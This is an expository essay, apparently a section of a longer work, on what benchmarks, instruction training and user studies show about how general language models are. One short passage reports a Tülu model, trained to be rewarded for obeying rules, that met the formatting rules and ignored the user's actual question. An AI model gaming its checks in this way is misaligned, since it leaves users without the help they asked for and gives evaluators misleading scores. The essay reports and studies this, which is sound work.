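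In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mostly from the scoring. The arithmetic is the same as in Janus's argument about long tasks. Suppose an answer takes ten independent steps and earns a mark only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time gets the whole answer right 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or about 11%. At 95% per step, it gets the whole answer right about 60% of the time, although the average number of correct steps has risen only from 8 to 9.5.

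Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by marking GPT models' answers to four-digit additions in two ways. As the models grew, the share of perfect answers jumped, while the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. When the researchers added more test questions, they found that even the small models got a few perfect answers, too few for the shorter test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or right-or-wrong multiple choice scoring. That share would be less striking if most of the tests used those two rules anyway. Better evidence comes from LaMDA, a family of Google models, whose jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers scored the probabilities it gave to the options instead of its final choice.

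Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six of their tasks, small models were getting better at predicting the right answer while their scores stayed near zero or at chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was "at best an incomplete explanation", since jumps also occur on tasks where the answer is a single choice. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives them some support. It followed models through training and scored them on MMLU by the probability they gave to the correct option. Performance still began to rise sharply only once the training loss had fallen below a certain point.

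Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, think that both sides overlooked luck. Training starts from random numbers, and researchers usually train one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers, and models of the same size differed only in their random starting numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than those it had trained on and one that mostly could not, with few in between. The split remained under continuous scoring. The proportion of models that succeeded rose gradually with size, so a researcher with one model per size might see a sudden jump or a steady climb. GPT-3's sudden improvement at addition could partly be luck of this kind, since there was only one model of each size.

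A second experiment by Zhao and colleagues bears more directly on what benchmarks measure. They scrambled the last layers of a model with half a billion parameters in 80 different ways, then retrained each copy on news articles mixed with some MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mix, some copies scored near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they had not learned to reply in the required format. The rest scored 25% or more. A model three times as large learned the format every time. Part of the jump on MMLU may therefore come from a better understanding of how to respond to a multiple-choice question.

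Researchers have not fully settled the dispute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all of them. Much of this dispute matters little to users, however. A person who needs the total of a column of figures can't use an answer with nine of its ten digits correct, so all-or-nothing scoring suits that task. The jump in usefulness is therefore real even if the underlying skill improved steadily. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the jump is simply easier to predict.

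### Scores that rise together

The best evidence for generality from benchmarks is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. If language models had many separate skills, a model's score in law would be a poor predictor of its score in programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten well-known benchmarks and found that a single common factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Roughly speaking, one overall grade for each model captures three quarters of the differences in their scores.

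Other studies found the same pattern. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a share of almost 70%, though up to three factors passed its statistical test, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, though some of its comparisons used as few as five models. It contrasts this with the 40–60% that psychologists usually find when they give people a range of mental tests.

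The contrast with people is unfair. If psychologists tested everyone between the ages of 4 and 40 together, scores in reading, arithmetic and long jump would all rise together, because adults are better than small children at all three. Lists of language models similarly mix small, old models with large, new ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a "comprehension" factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count. So the common factor may not be a single ability inside the model. But this hardly weakens the case for scale, because enthusiasts predicted that larger models would be better at nearly everything.

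The common factor also reflects how models rank, not how good they are. Every model could be hopeless at reversing words without affecting their ranking on other tests. The tests are also similar to each other. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* presents its result partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, since a strong common factor may mean that many of them measure the same thing. Scores on ten tests made up largely of questions with one right answer might well correlate and still be a poor guide to how well models handle household budgets.

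### ARC-AGI-3

Models have also caught up quickly on tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize, a non-profit, publishes a series of these tests. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 solved 3% of that year's puzzles. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved 95.8%.

ARC-AGI-3, the successor, consists of small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

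Astra got that score with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The setup is the software that presents the game to the model and passes on its moves. With the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. Which model looks better therefore depends on which of Astra's scores one uses.

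Astra's two scores are both valid, but they measure different things. The 100% shows that the model has the ability, and the 70.3% shows how much of it remains when nobody has tailored the software. A company can build a good setup into its product, and customers can then benefit without knowing about it. But the setup has to suit the kind of task the customer brings, and it is easier to build one for a known series of games than for whatever a stranger might type. Even so, a rise from under 1% to 70% with the standard setup is hard to reconcile with the view that models can only do what is familiar from their training text.

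### Test questions in the training text

A model may score well on a public test because the test was in its training text. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Instead, they flagged every test item that shared a run of 13 words with the training text and scored GPT-3 again on the rest. This flagged more than half of the items on a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed.

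Some of the flags were false alarms. On three reading tests, over 90% of the items were flagged, but in every case the researchers checked by hand, the training text contained the passage and not the questions and answers. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, GPT-3's score fell by 3 points without the flagged items. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, fell by a similar amount, so the flagged questions may just have been easier. For arithmetic, the researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit test additions and found 17.

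Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, are much more pessimistic. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on samples of MMLU and reported three main results:

- A web search found 13.8% of 513 questions online together with their answers.
- When they reworded 100 questions so as to describe things indirectly, average accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points, from 61.5% to 54.5%.
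- When they blanked out a word in the question or one of the wrong options, the models filled the gap well enough to count as having memorised 72.5% of the questions.

The third figure is the most alarming and the least convincing. Reddy M and Karmakar compare the models' guesses at the missing word with random picks from the whole vocabulary, which would be right about once in 50,000 tries. But language models are trained to fill gaps from context, and an educated person who had never seen the question would often guess the word too. A fair comparison would use new questions of the same kind.

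The drop after rewording is better evidence, though it also has problems. Some of the drop may come from harder questions, because a reader who sees "the emperor who lost at Waterloo" has to work out first that this means Napoleon. The models also differed a lot. GPT-4o did not get worse, while Qwen3-235B lost 14.6 points. Breaking the same results down by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points instead of 7.0, and the paper does not explain the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, barely better than guessing. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual form of memorisation, but they report no check that their program read the model's answers correctly.

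The paper also estimates that contamination adds 3 to 5 points to scores, depending on the subject area. This estimate is more an assumption than a measurement, because it comes from multiplying accuracy by the share of questions found online and then by 0.4. Even if memorised wording explained the whole 7-point drop, the models would still average 54.5% on questions where guessing gives 25%. Contamination on that scale would matter a great deal for ranking models that are two points apart, but much less for judging whether they know any law or biology.

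The usual remedy is to use questions that can't be in the model's training data. Researchers rewrote MMLU to remove contamination, and Reddy M and Karmakar note that scores fell and the ranking changed on the new version, MMLU-CF. Perrett and colleagues chose their contest partly because nobody had published the entries. Random sums are easier still to produce. However, outsiders can't check private tests for mistakes, and developers can still train a model on the same type of question. That isn't cheating, but the score may then overstate what the model can do outside the test.

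### Whether any test can stand for everything

New test questions don't answer the objection that Raji, Bender and colleagues raised in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). They argue that a benchmark is always a limited collection that particular people put together for particular reasons, so it can't measure general ability, however large it gets. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. After many rooms of assorted objects, he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as if they, too, contained everything.

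Pollsters can interview a thousand people and draw useful conclusions about millions because they choose the thousand at random. Nobody chose the items of MMLU or BIG-Bench at random from the things people want done, because there was no list to draw from. The builders used existing exams or tasks that volunteers sent in. The definition of generality proposed by Moreno Casares and colleagues suggests a way around this, since it starts from how often each kind of everyday task comes up. A random sample of real requests would support a claim about requests of that sort. The claim would not cover every task, but a company choosing an assistant for its staff doesn't need it to.

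Another reply is that a few tests can stand in for many if scores on unlike tests rise together, but this is justified only for the tests on which it has been checked. *One Capability or Many?* found a dominant common factor, but its analyses of how benchmarks correlate and what they predict gave conflicting results for benchmarks of economic work. Even a benchmark that sampled requests perfectly would leave out the person making them. For instance, high scores on medical benchmarks have failed to predict how well members of the public do when they use the same models.

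## How instruction training lets anyone direct a model

A base model often continues a request instead of carrying it out, so early users of GPT-3 learned to phrase their tasks as texts for the model to complete. Instruction training made most of this rephrasing unnecessary.

### Tasks disguised as texts

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) lists prompts modelled on those that OpenAI's customers sent to GPT-3. The prompt for baby names is the start of a list for the model to continue, "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." The prompt for a simple summary is a story in which a second-grader asks what a passage means. The passage follows, and the last line says that the writer rephrased it in plain terms. Customers of the later, instruction-trained models could just write "Summarize this for a second-grade student".

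The skill in prompting models like GPT-3 was working out what kind of document would contain the answer. In a 2021 discussion of these models, nostalgebraist described getting the best results by no longer asking whether the model knew something and instead asking how to put it "in a form likely to be common in the training data".

GPT-3 could respond oddly to direct requests. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments, also in French. Asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options and didn't pick one, though it did answer the question about half the time. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, so the examples don't show how common it was.

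To test GPT-3 fairly, two of the researchers competed to find an opening text that would get it to follow instructions. Each spent an hour searching, and the winning text became part of a stronger baseline. Most users would not have known that such a text could help, let alone how to find one.

### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

InstructGPT was OpenAI's name for the versions of GPT-3 it trained to follow instructions. Training the first one required examples of plain instructions, but customers rarely sent any to GPT-3, so about 40 contractors wrote the first examples. OpenAI trained an early model on them, released it in early 2021, and collected the requests that customers typed into it.

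**Demonstrations.** The contractors wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict these replies token by token, as it had earlier trained the model on web text.

Contractors ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer.

**A reward model.** OpenAI then altered a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters so that it produced a single number, *r*, for any prompt and answer. For each pair, the training procedure tried to reduce

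loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that a rater would choose the first answer.

Suppose a contractor compares two letters to a landlord about a broken boiler and prefers the one that asks for a repair date. The reward model scores that letter 0.4 and the other 1.2. The gap of −0.8 gives the contractor's choice a probability of only 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the first score and lower the second. If the scores become 1.5 and 0.7, the gap is 0.8, the probability rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37. Scores of 101.5 and 100.7 would give the same loss, because the loss depends only on the gap. OpenAI fixed the zero point by making the scores of the contractors' own demonstrations average 0.

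In a separate check, reward models correctly predicted contractors' choices 72.4% of the time when trained on those contractors' rankings, and 69.6% of the time when trained on other contractors' rankings. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the models could hardly have done much better.

**Reinforcement learning.** Finally, the model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The danger is that the reward model is only a stand-in for people, and a model that trains against it for long enough may find strange texts that score well and that nobody would like. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model trained on demonstrations:

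*r*(answer) − β × log(*P*new(answer) / *P*old(answer))

*P*old is the probability that the demonstration-trained model gives the answer, *P*new is the probability that the model now gives it, and β sets how heavily drift is penalized. If β = 0.02 and each token in a 100-token answer has become 1.5 times as probable, the logarithm of *P*new/*P*old is 100 × log 1.5, or about 40.5, so the penalty is 0.81. An answer with a reward of 2.0 then counts for only 1.19, less than an answer with a reward of 1.5 whose probability hasn't changed.

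This last step made the model worse at several public benchmarks. Mixing in some of the original text-prediction training recovered most of the loss, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation. For the largest model, the demonstration and reinforcement runs together used less than 2% as much computation as training GPT-3.

### What the raters preferred

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on requests from customers whose prompts they had not used in training. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, the finding that drew the most attention. The table compares the largest InstructGPT with other versions of GPT-3 of the same size.

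| Opponent | Raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with the winning opening text | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 | 79% |

FLAN and T0 are academic collections of public language tasks in which every task comes with a written instruction. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. Both versions beat plain GPT-3 and roughly matched GPT-3 given the best-performing opening text, but they did worse than a model trained on only 13,000 demonstrations.

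Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of task in the data. Academic datasets favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classifying a text or answering a question about it. These made up about 18% of customers' requests, while brainstorming and writing something new made up about 57%. The preference for easily marked tasks, which makes benchmarks unlike ordinary requests, can therefore also affect a model's training, and a million examples do not correct for it.

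The raters were the contractors OpenAI had hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI and selected with a screening test. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and three quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, so the model had not just learned the first group's tastes.

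The customers were also an unusual group. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, and at least 96% of the prompts and instructions were in English. The raters had not written the requests they judged, so they had to guess what the customers wanted. The percentages therefore measure what paid raters thought would help some early adopters, rather than what members of the public get done with a model.

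The comparison could also have been unfair to GPT-3, because customers had written the test prompts for models that accept instructions. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with prompts customers had written for GPT-3, and the results barely changed.

### What this means for scale alone

For someone typing a plain request, a little instruction training improved a model's responses more than increasing its parameter count over a hundredfold. This is strong evidence that scale alone does not make models general, at least for models of GPT-3's size.

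Raters' preference for the small model does not show that it was more able than GPT-3. Raters judge both whether an answer does what the customer asked and how well it does it, and GPT-3 often failed at the first. The winning opening text reduced InstructGPT's lead from 85% to 71% without changing GPT-3's parameters, so GPT-3 clearly had abilities that plain requests did not bring out. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the larger InstructGPT models improved on GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter one did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size.

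Scaling up a base model can't ensure that it follows instructions. Even a perfect predictor would sometimes continue a bare request instead of carrying it out, as GPT-3 did with the one about the skateboarding cat. Better prediction would help when the prompt makes clear that an answer comes next, but otherwise the user has to supply more context or the developer has to change the training.

### Whether the training adds abilities

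InstructGPT followed some kinds of instructions that were rare in its instruction data. Only a tiny part of that data involved code or languages other than English, but the model wrote the story about the frog in French and explained the code more or less correctly. However, it often replied in English to requests in other languages. The contractors' examples were probably too few to teach it French or programming. More likely, it had already learned both from web text, and instruction training taught it to use them on request.

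In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this into a general claim, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from predicting text, and that later training teaches it which format to use when replying to users. If so, a few good examples should be enough for that later training. They trained LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, without reinforcement learning on 1,000 prompts and replies, most of which they took from question-and-answer websites or wrote themselves.

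Crowd workers judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. They judged LIMA's answers at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65% of cases. LIMA also beat a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. In side experiments on a smaller model, varied prompts and carefully chosen replies helped, but more examples of the same sort did not, which fits the failure of FLAN and T0.

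The evidence that LIMA could handle new kinds of request is weaker. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 answers by hand, but 43 were to prompts that resembled a training example in format. They added 13 unfamiliar prompts to the remaining seven, and four of the 20 answers failed, compared with six of the original 50. These numbers are too small to show whether unfamiliar prompts were harder. Most of the test prompts also came from members of the research team, who had been in contact with the colleagues who wrote training prompts.

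In the same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such ratings can be misleading. They trained base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, academic subjects and programming, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse.

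In one example, ChatGPT and a model that imitates it answer a technical question about machine learning. Both answers open with an overview, list differences and close with a summary, but ChatGPT's is mostly correct and the imitator's is entirely wrong. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject can judge them only by their layout and confident tone.

This supports the hypothesis, since training on ChatGPT's answers changed how the models replied and added nothing to what they knew. Larger base models, by contrast, did better on the tests and in the ratings. But it weakens LIMA's own evidence, which consisted largely of votes by crowd workers. Those votes can't tell us whether LIMA had GPT-4's abilities or only its manner. (The InstructGPT study is less exposed to this objection because it also counted invented facts. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text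 supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of answers and GPT-3 in 41%.)

Further training can add knowledge if it targets that knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on ChatGPT's answers to 6,000 trivia questions written in the style of one of the tests, and its score on that test rose sharply. So the superficial alignment hypothesis can't be true of all further training, and its supporters need to say how much training still counts as superficial. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that studies like LIMA show only that light methods work to some degree.

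Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the yes-or-no question with a measurement. They look for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task using the base model. The program's length includes any examples, prompts or parameter changes it contains, in compressed form. If a short program is enough, the base model already held most of what the task requires.

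None of the three base models got more than 29.6% right unaided on a test of school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short paragraph, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Following instructions required larger programs. The base models needed a little over a megabyte to reach their best scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model obeys simple rules. That is still very little compared with the terabytes of text used to train them.

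The developers of two of these models also released fully trained versions, for which about a kilobyte was enough. So most of the further training seems to have made existing abilities easier to reach. But it also raised the best score that any program achieved. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the best score rose from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval and from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the developers included training data for both tests.

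### Rules the developers did not train for

InstructGPT had trouble with requests that set several conditions at once, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Researchers later built tests around such conditions. The best known, IFEval, uses 25 types of rule that a short program can check, such as a minimum word count. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored over 80% on it.

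Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned the 25 specific rules rather than how to follow rules in general. Their test, IFBench, adds 58 new types of rule to real users' prompts. One rule requires the response to contain two statements for every question, and another requires every nth word to be in French. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

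Failing such a test is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand commands. One of the paper's examples is a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. A model that writes a good recipe but repeats "cream" has identified the task and missed a condition that most cooks would also fail to meet.

A model can also pass a test of instruction following without doing the task. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning that rewarded it only for obeying rules. One user asked what discount would maximise a flower shop's profit, and also asked for certain words and some highlighting. A model trained this way repeated the required words in bold and never answered the question. Adding a reward model that judged the whole answer reduced the problem but lost much of the gain in obeying rules, as the table shows. AlpacaEval,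 in the last column, measures how helpful answers are in general.

| Tülu, 8 billion parameters | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded for obeying rules | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewarded for rules and overall quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Vergara-Browne and colleagues provide another reason for caution about such scores. A network that had never been trained to predict text scored 26.6% on IFEval after they gave it a small amount of adaptation. Presumably, nonsense can satisfy some of the test's instructions, such as avoiding commas.

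Scores on IFBench have risen a great deal since 2025. Artificial Analysis' public ranking, *IFBench Benchmark*, lists xAI's Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by another Grok model and MiniMax-M3, both at 82.9%. Pyatkin and colleagues published 29 additional rules for training alongside their test, so developers may have trained their models on similar rules. Even so, models now follow most rules of a kind that earlier models failed to follow more than half the time.

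A model's general ability doesn't fully determine how well it follows instructions. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% on the test, while the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. Yet one of those models, Claude Opus 4.7, was only three points behind GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability. Google's lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did as well on IFBench as the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis says this is because developers concentrate on programming and tool use, and progress there rarely makes models better at following complicated instructions. If he is right, users can't count on models following instructions better just because their general ability improves.

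How well a model follows a condition also depends on where the condition applies. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked models to draft documents under various conditions. Some tasks came with an outline and attached conditions to single sections, such as writing the history section in German. Others had no outline, and every condition applied to the whole document, as when someone asks for a friendly letter that stays under a page and doesn't mention the dog. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 with outlines and 0.71 without them, even though the tasks without outlines had far fewer conditions. No model scored above 0.85 on any set of tasks without outlines. GPT-5 nano, a small model, averaged only 0.59 with outlines but matched GPT-5.5 without them. Another model did part of the marking and agreed only moderately well with human judges, so small differences mean little.

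Similar gaps appear when models work as agents, using tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026), most strong models reached the goals they were given, but some scored 20 to 30 points below the best at following instructions along the way. This may be partly because models habitually pursue the usual aim of a familiar task. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tested small models on familiar tasks with instructions that conflicted with that aim, and found that models able to do the task could still fail to follow the instruction.

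To test agents, *MultiVerse* (2026) took tasks that a reference model could do and added instructions about how to behave, in some cases until the model failed. Its failure rates can therefore be compared with one another, but they don't show how often agents fail in everyday use. Across models, agents most often broke instructions about what to say and how to format it, which procedures to follow, and when to ask the user a question instead of making an assumption. Agents often failed to get missing information from the user, although GPT 6 Astra broke only 1.1% of the instructions about asking.

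## The 2022 test of GPT-3 with untrained users

The percentages in the InstructGPT study come from paid raters judging answers to other people's requests. In a paper published the same year, Moreno Casares and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary use. They gave volunteers everyday tasks, some with GPT-3's help and some without, and compared the results and the time spent.

The 2022 paper objects that the researchers behind GPT-3's published successes had chosen the tasks, searched for the best prompts and read the output leniently. It illustrates lenient reading with a model that completes "The sum of 13 and 2 is" with "15, and the sum of 13 and 2 is 17". A marker who stops at the comma would count this as correct, but a user who needed the sum would be left with two different answers. Results obtained this way can show what a model is able to do, but they leave out the effort of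 finding a good prompt and interpreting the reply, which ordinary users have to do themselves.

### Counting the user's work

The paper's remedy is to compare the total cost of doing *n* similar tasks with and without a model. With a model, the cost is

average over prompts of [α*D* + *n* × average of (*L* + γ(*W* + *U*) + δ*V*)]

Suppose a clerk has to tell a dozen customers how their investments did. *D* is the one-off effort of realising that the prompt has to state who is writing, to whom and what happened. The other terms recur with every customer. *W*, *U* and *V* are the effort of filling in the name and figures, finding the email in the output, and checking it, while *L* covers whatever is still wrong with the email the clerk sends.

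In this scheme, checking means seeing whether the answer makes sense and is useful, rather than redoing the task. This takes seconds for a picture but may take as long as the original work for a calculation. A model is therefore most likely to be worth using on tasks that are easy to describe and judge but hard to do.

The formula addresses the complaint about prompts by averaging over them, weighting each by how often people would write it. A benchmark usually reports the result for one carefully chosen prompt. In Janus's test, GPT-3 sorted 28% of lists correctly with a plain description of the task and 76% with a prompt that imitated software documentation. If nine users in ten wrote the plain description and the tenth wrote the documentation prompt, the average accuracy would be 33%.

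Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2023), in *Your Prompt is My Command*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, concluded that a model is only general for a particular user. They add up, over all tasks and prompts,

(how often the user needs the task) × (how likely the user is to write that prompt) × (the net benefit if they do)

Suppose that a good prompt for some task saves five minutes and a bad one wastes two. Using the same model, a beginner who finds the good prompt one time in five loses an average of 0.6 minutes per task, while an experienced user who finds it four times in five gains 3.6. Their list of drawbacks also includes some that the 2022 formula leaves out, such as the time users spend learning what a model can do and the harm from trusting its overconfident answers.

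### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A task takes ten minutes by hand. With the model, the user spends six minutes once on working out how to ask, and then three and a half minutes per task: one on writing the prompt, half a minute on finding the answer and two on checking it. If the model never fails and its answers are as good as the user's own, it pays off when

6 + 3.5*n* < 10*n*, or *n* > 0.92.

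So it pays from the very first task, though only by half a minute. Now suppose that 30% of the answers are unusable, that the user always notices, and that each failure means doing the task by hand after all. That adds 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes per task on average, and the model pays off when

6 + 6.5*n* < 10*n*, or *n* > 1.71.

| Number of tasks | By hand | With the model, no failures | With the model, 30% redone |
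|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 min | 9.5 min | 12.5 min |
| 2 | 20 min | 13 min | 19 min |
| 10 | 100 min | 41 min | 71 min |

The user with a 30% failure rate needs at least two tasks to benefit from using the model. Above a failure rate of 65%, no number of tasks is enough, because each task costs more with the model than without it.

The time a user first spends finding a good prompt can matter as much as the model's failures. Two of OpenAI's researchers each spent an hour looking for one with GPT-3. A user who did the same would need ten tasks to recover the hour if the model never failed, and eighteen if it failed 30% of the time.

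The user could also save time by not checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) evaluates that choice by dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task that slip through. Here, skipping the check cuts the time per task from 6.5 minutes to 1.5 but lets through 0.3 errors, so it makes sense only if an error takes less than 5/0.3, or about 17, minutes to fix later.

### Seventy volunteers and 432 prompts

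Moreno Casares and colleagues recruited volunteers through social networks and internet forums and randomly divided them into two groups. The 36 people in one group used GPT-3, and the 34 in the other worked alone. The two groups worked for about 52 hours in total.

The team wanted a few tasks to represent everyday life in general. They took four broad categories from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists use to classify human mental abilities, and chose one task for each. Each task had three versions of increasing difficulty.

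| Ability | Task | What made it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Apply discounts to a price | More operations |
| Communication | Email a customer about the result of an investment | Worse news |
| Reasoning | Propose a recipe from given ingredients and utensils | More ingredients and utensils |
| Creative writing | Write a song about animals for a two-year-old | More animals |

The group with GPT-3 filled in two questionnaires. In the first, the volunteers read an explanation of what an "autocompletion" system is, with some examples, and wrote a prompt for each of the 12 cases, for a total of 36 × 12 = 432 prompts. The researchers then ran the prompts through GPT-3. In the second questionnaire, each volunteer received the replies to their own prompts, picked out the relevant part of each and rated its usefulness from 1 to 5. The other group did the 12 cases by hand and rated their own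 answers on the same scale.

The questionnaires recorded times as well as answers. The researchers assumed that the first case of each task took *D* + *W* and the next two only *W*, so they calculated *D* from the difference. They used median times because some volunteers got distracted despite instructions not to take breaks. They converted each rating *s* into a loss of 1 − (*s* − 1)/4, so a rating of 5 (perfect) gives a loss of 0 and a rating of 1 (useless) gives a loss of 1.

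### What GPT-3's help was worth

| Task | Time with GPT-3 | Loss with GPT-3 | Loss by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | longer | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Email | longer | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Recipe | longer | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Song | no clear difference | 0.47 | 0.47 |

On the discount and email tasks, volunteers using GPT-3 took longer and got worse results, and both differences are too large to be due to chance. On the recipe task, they took longer and rated the results the same. Because GPT-3 saved no time and improved no results on these three tasks, no weighting of time and quality in the formula would favor using it.

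The paper's summary doesn't quite match its figures. It states that GPT-3 had a higher loss on all three tasks, but the losses for recipes are equal. It also reports an advantage for GPT-3 on songs, where the measured result is a tie. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

GPT-3 may have done better at songs because a song about a cat and a dog needs almost no information from the user, while the email has to contain facts that only the user has. A third of the email prompts did not give GPT-3 enough information to write the email, compared with at most 14% for any other task. The volunteers also spent far longer working out how to ask for the email. The paper instead attributes the better result for songs to language models doing best at generative tasks. That explanation is less likely, because GPT-3 did badly at writing the email, which is also a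 generative task.

From these results and a further test of command understanding, the paper concludes that models like GPT-3 were "far from becoming general-purpose systems in the wild".

### Misunderstanding or incompetence

The study was also meant to find out why GPT-3 failed. The paper divides alignment, the match between what a user wants and what a model does, into intent, understanding and competence. It sets intent aside on the grounds that a language model is not an agent and can be assumed to "want" to do the task. (This is harder to assume of models trained by reinforcement learning. The Tülu model that repeated the required words and ignored the florist's question may have had the understanding and the competence, but its training had rewarded something else.)

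To distinguish failure to identify the task from limited competence, Moreno Casares and colleagues looked at how the loss changes with difficulty. Nearly any competent system can do a trivially easy case, so a system that fails one has probably not identified the task. If the loss starts low and rises as the cases get harder, the rise reflects the limits of the system's competence.

In a simplified version, an answer is either right or worthless. If *u* is the chance that the model identifies the task and *c* is the chance that it then answers correctly, the loss is 1 − *uc*. On a case so easy that *c* = 1, the loss is 1 − *u*, the chance that the model fails to identify the task.

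This test could not use usefulness ratings, because people do not find it useful to be told the price of a two-for-one offer, even when the answer is correct. Instead, a member of the research team scored how well each answer completed the task. For discounts, the loss rose with difficulty, as the method requires, but it was already 0.71 for the easiest case. The paper interprets this high starting loss as a sign that GPT-3 often failed to understand the command. For the other three tasks, the loss showed no clear trend, so the method could not separate the two causes.

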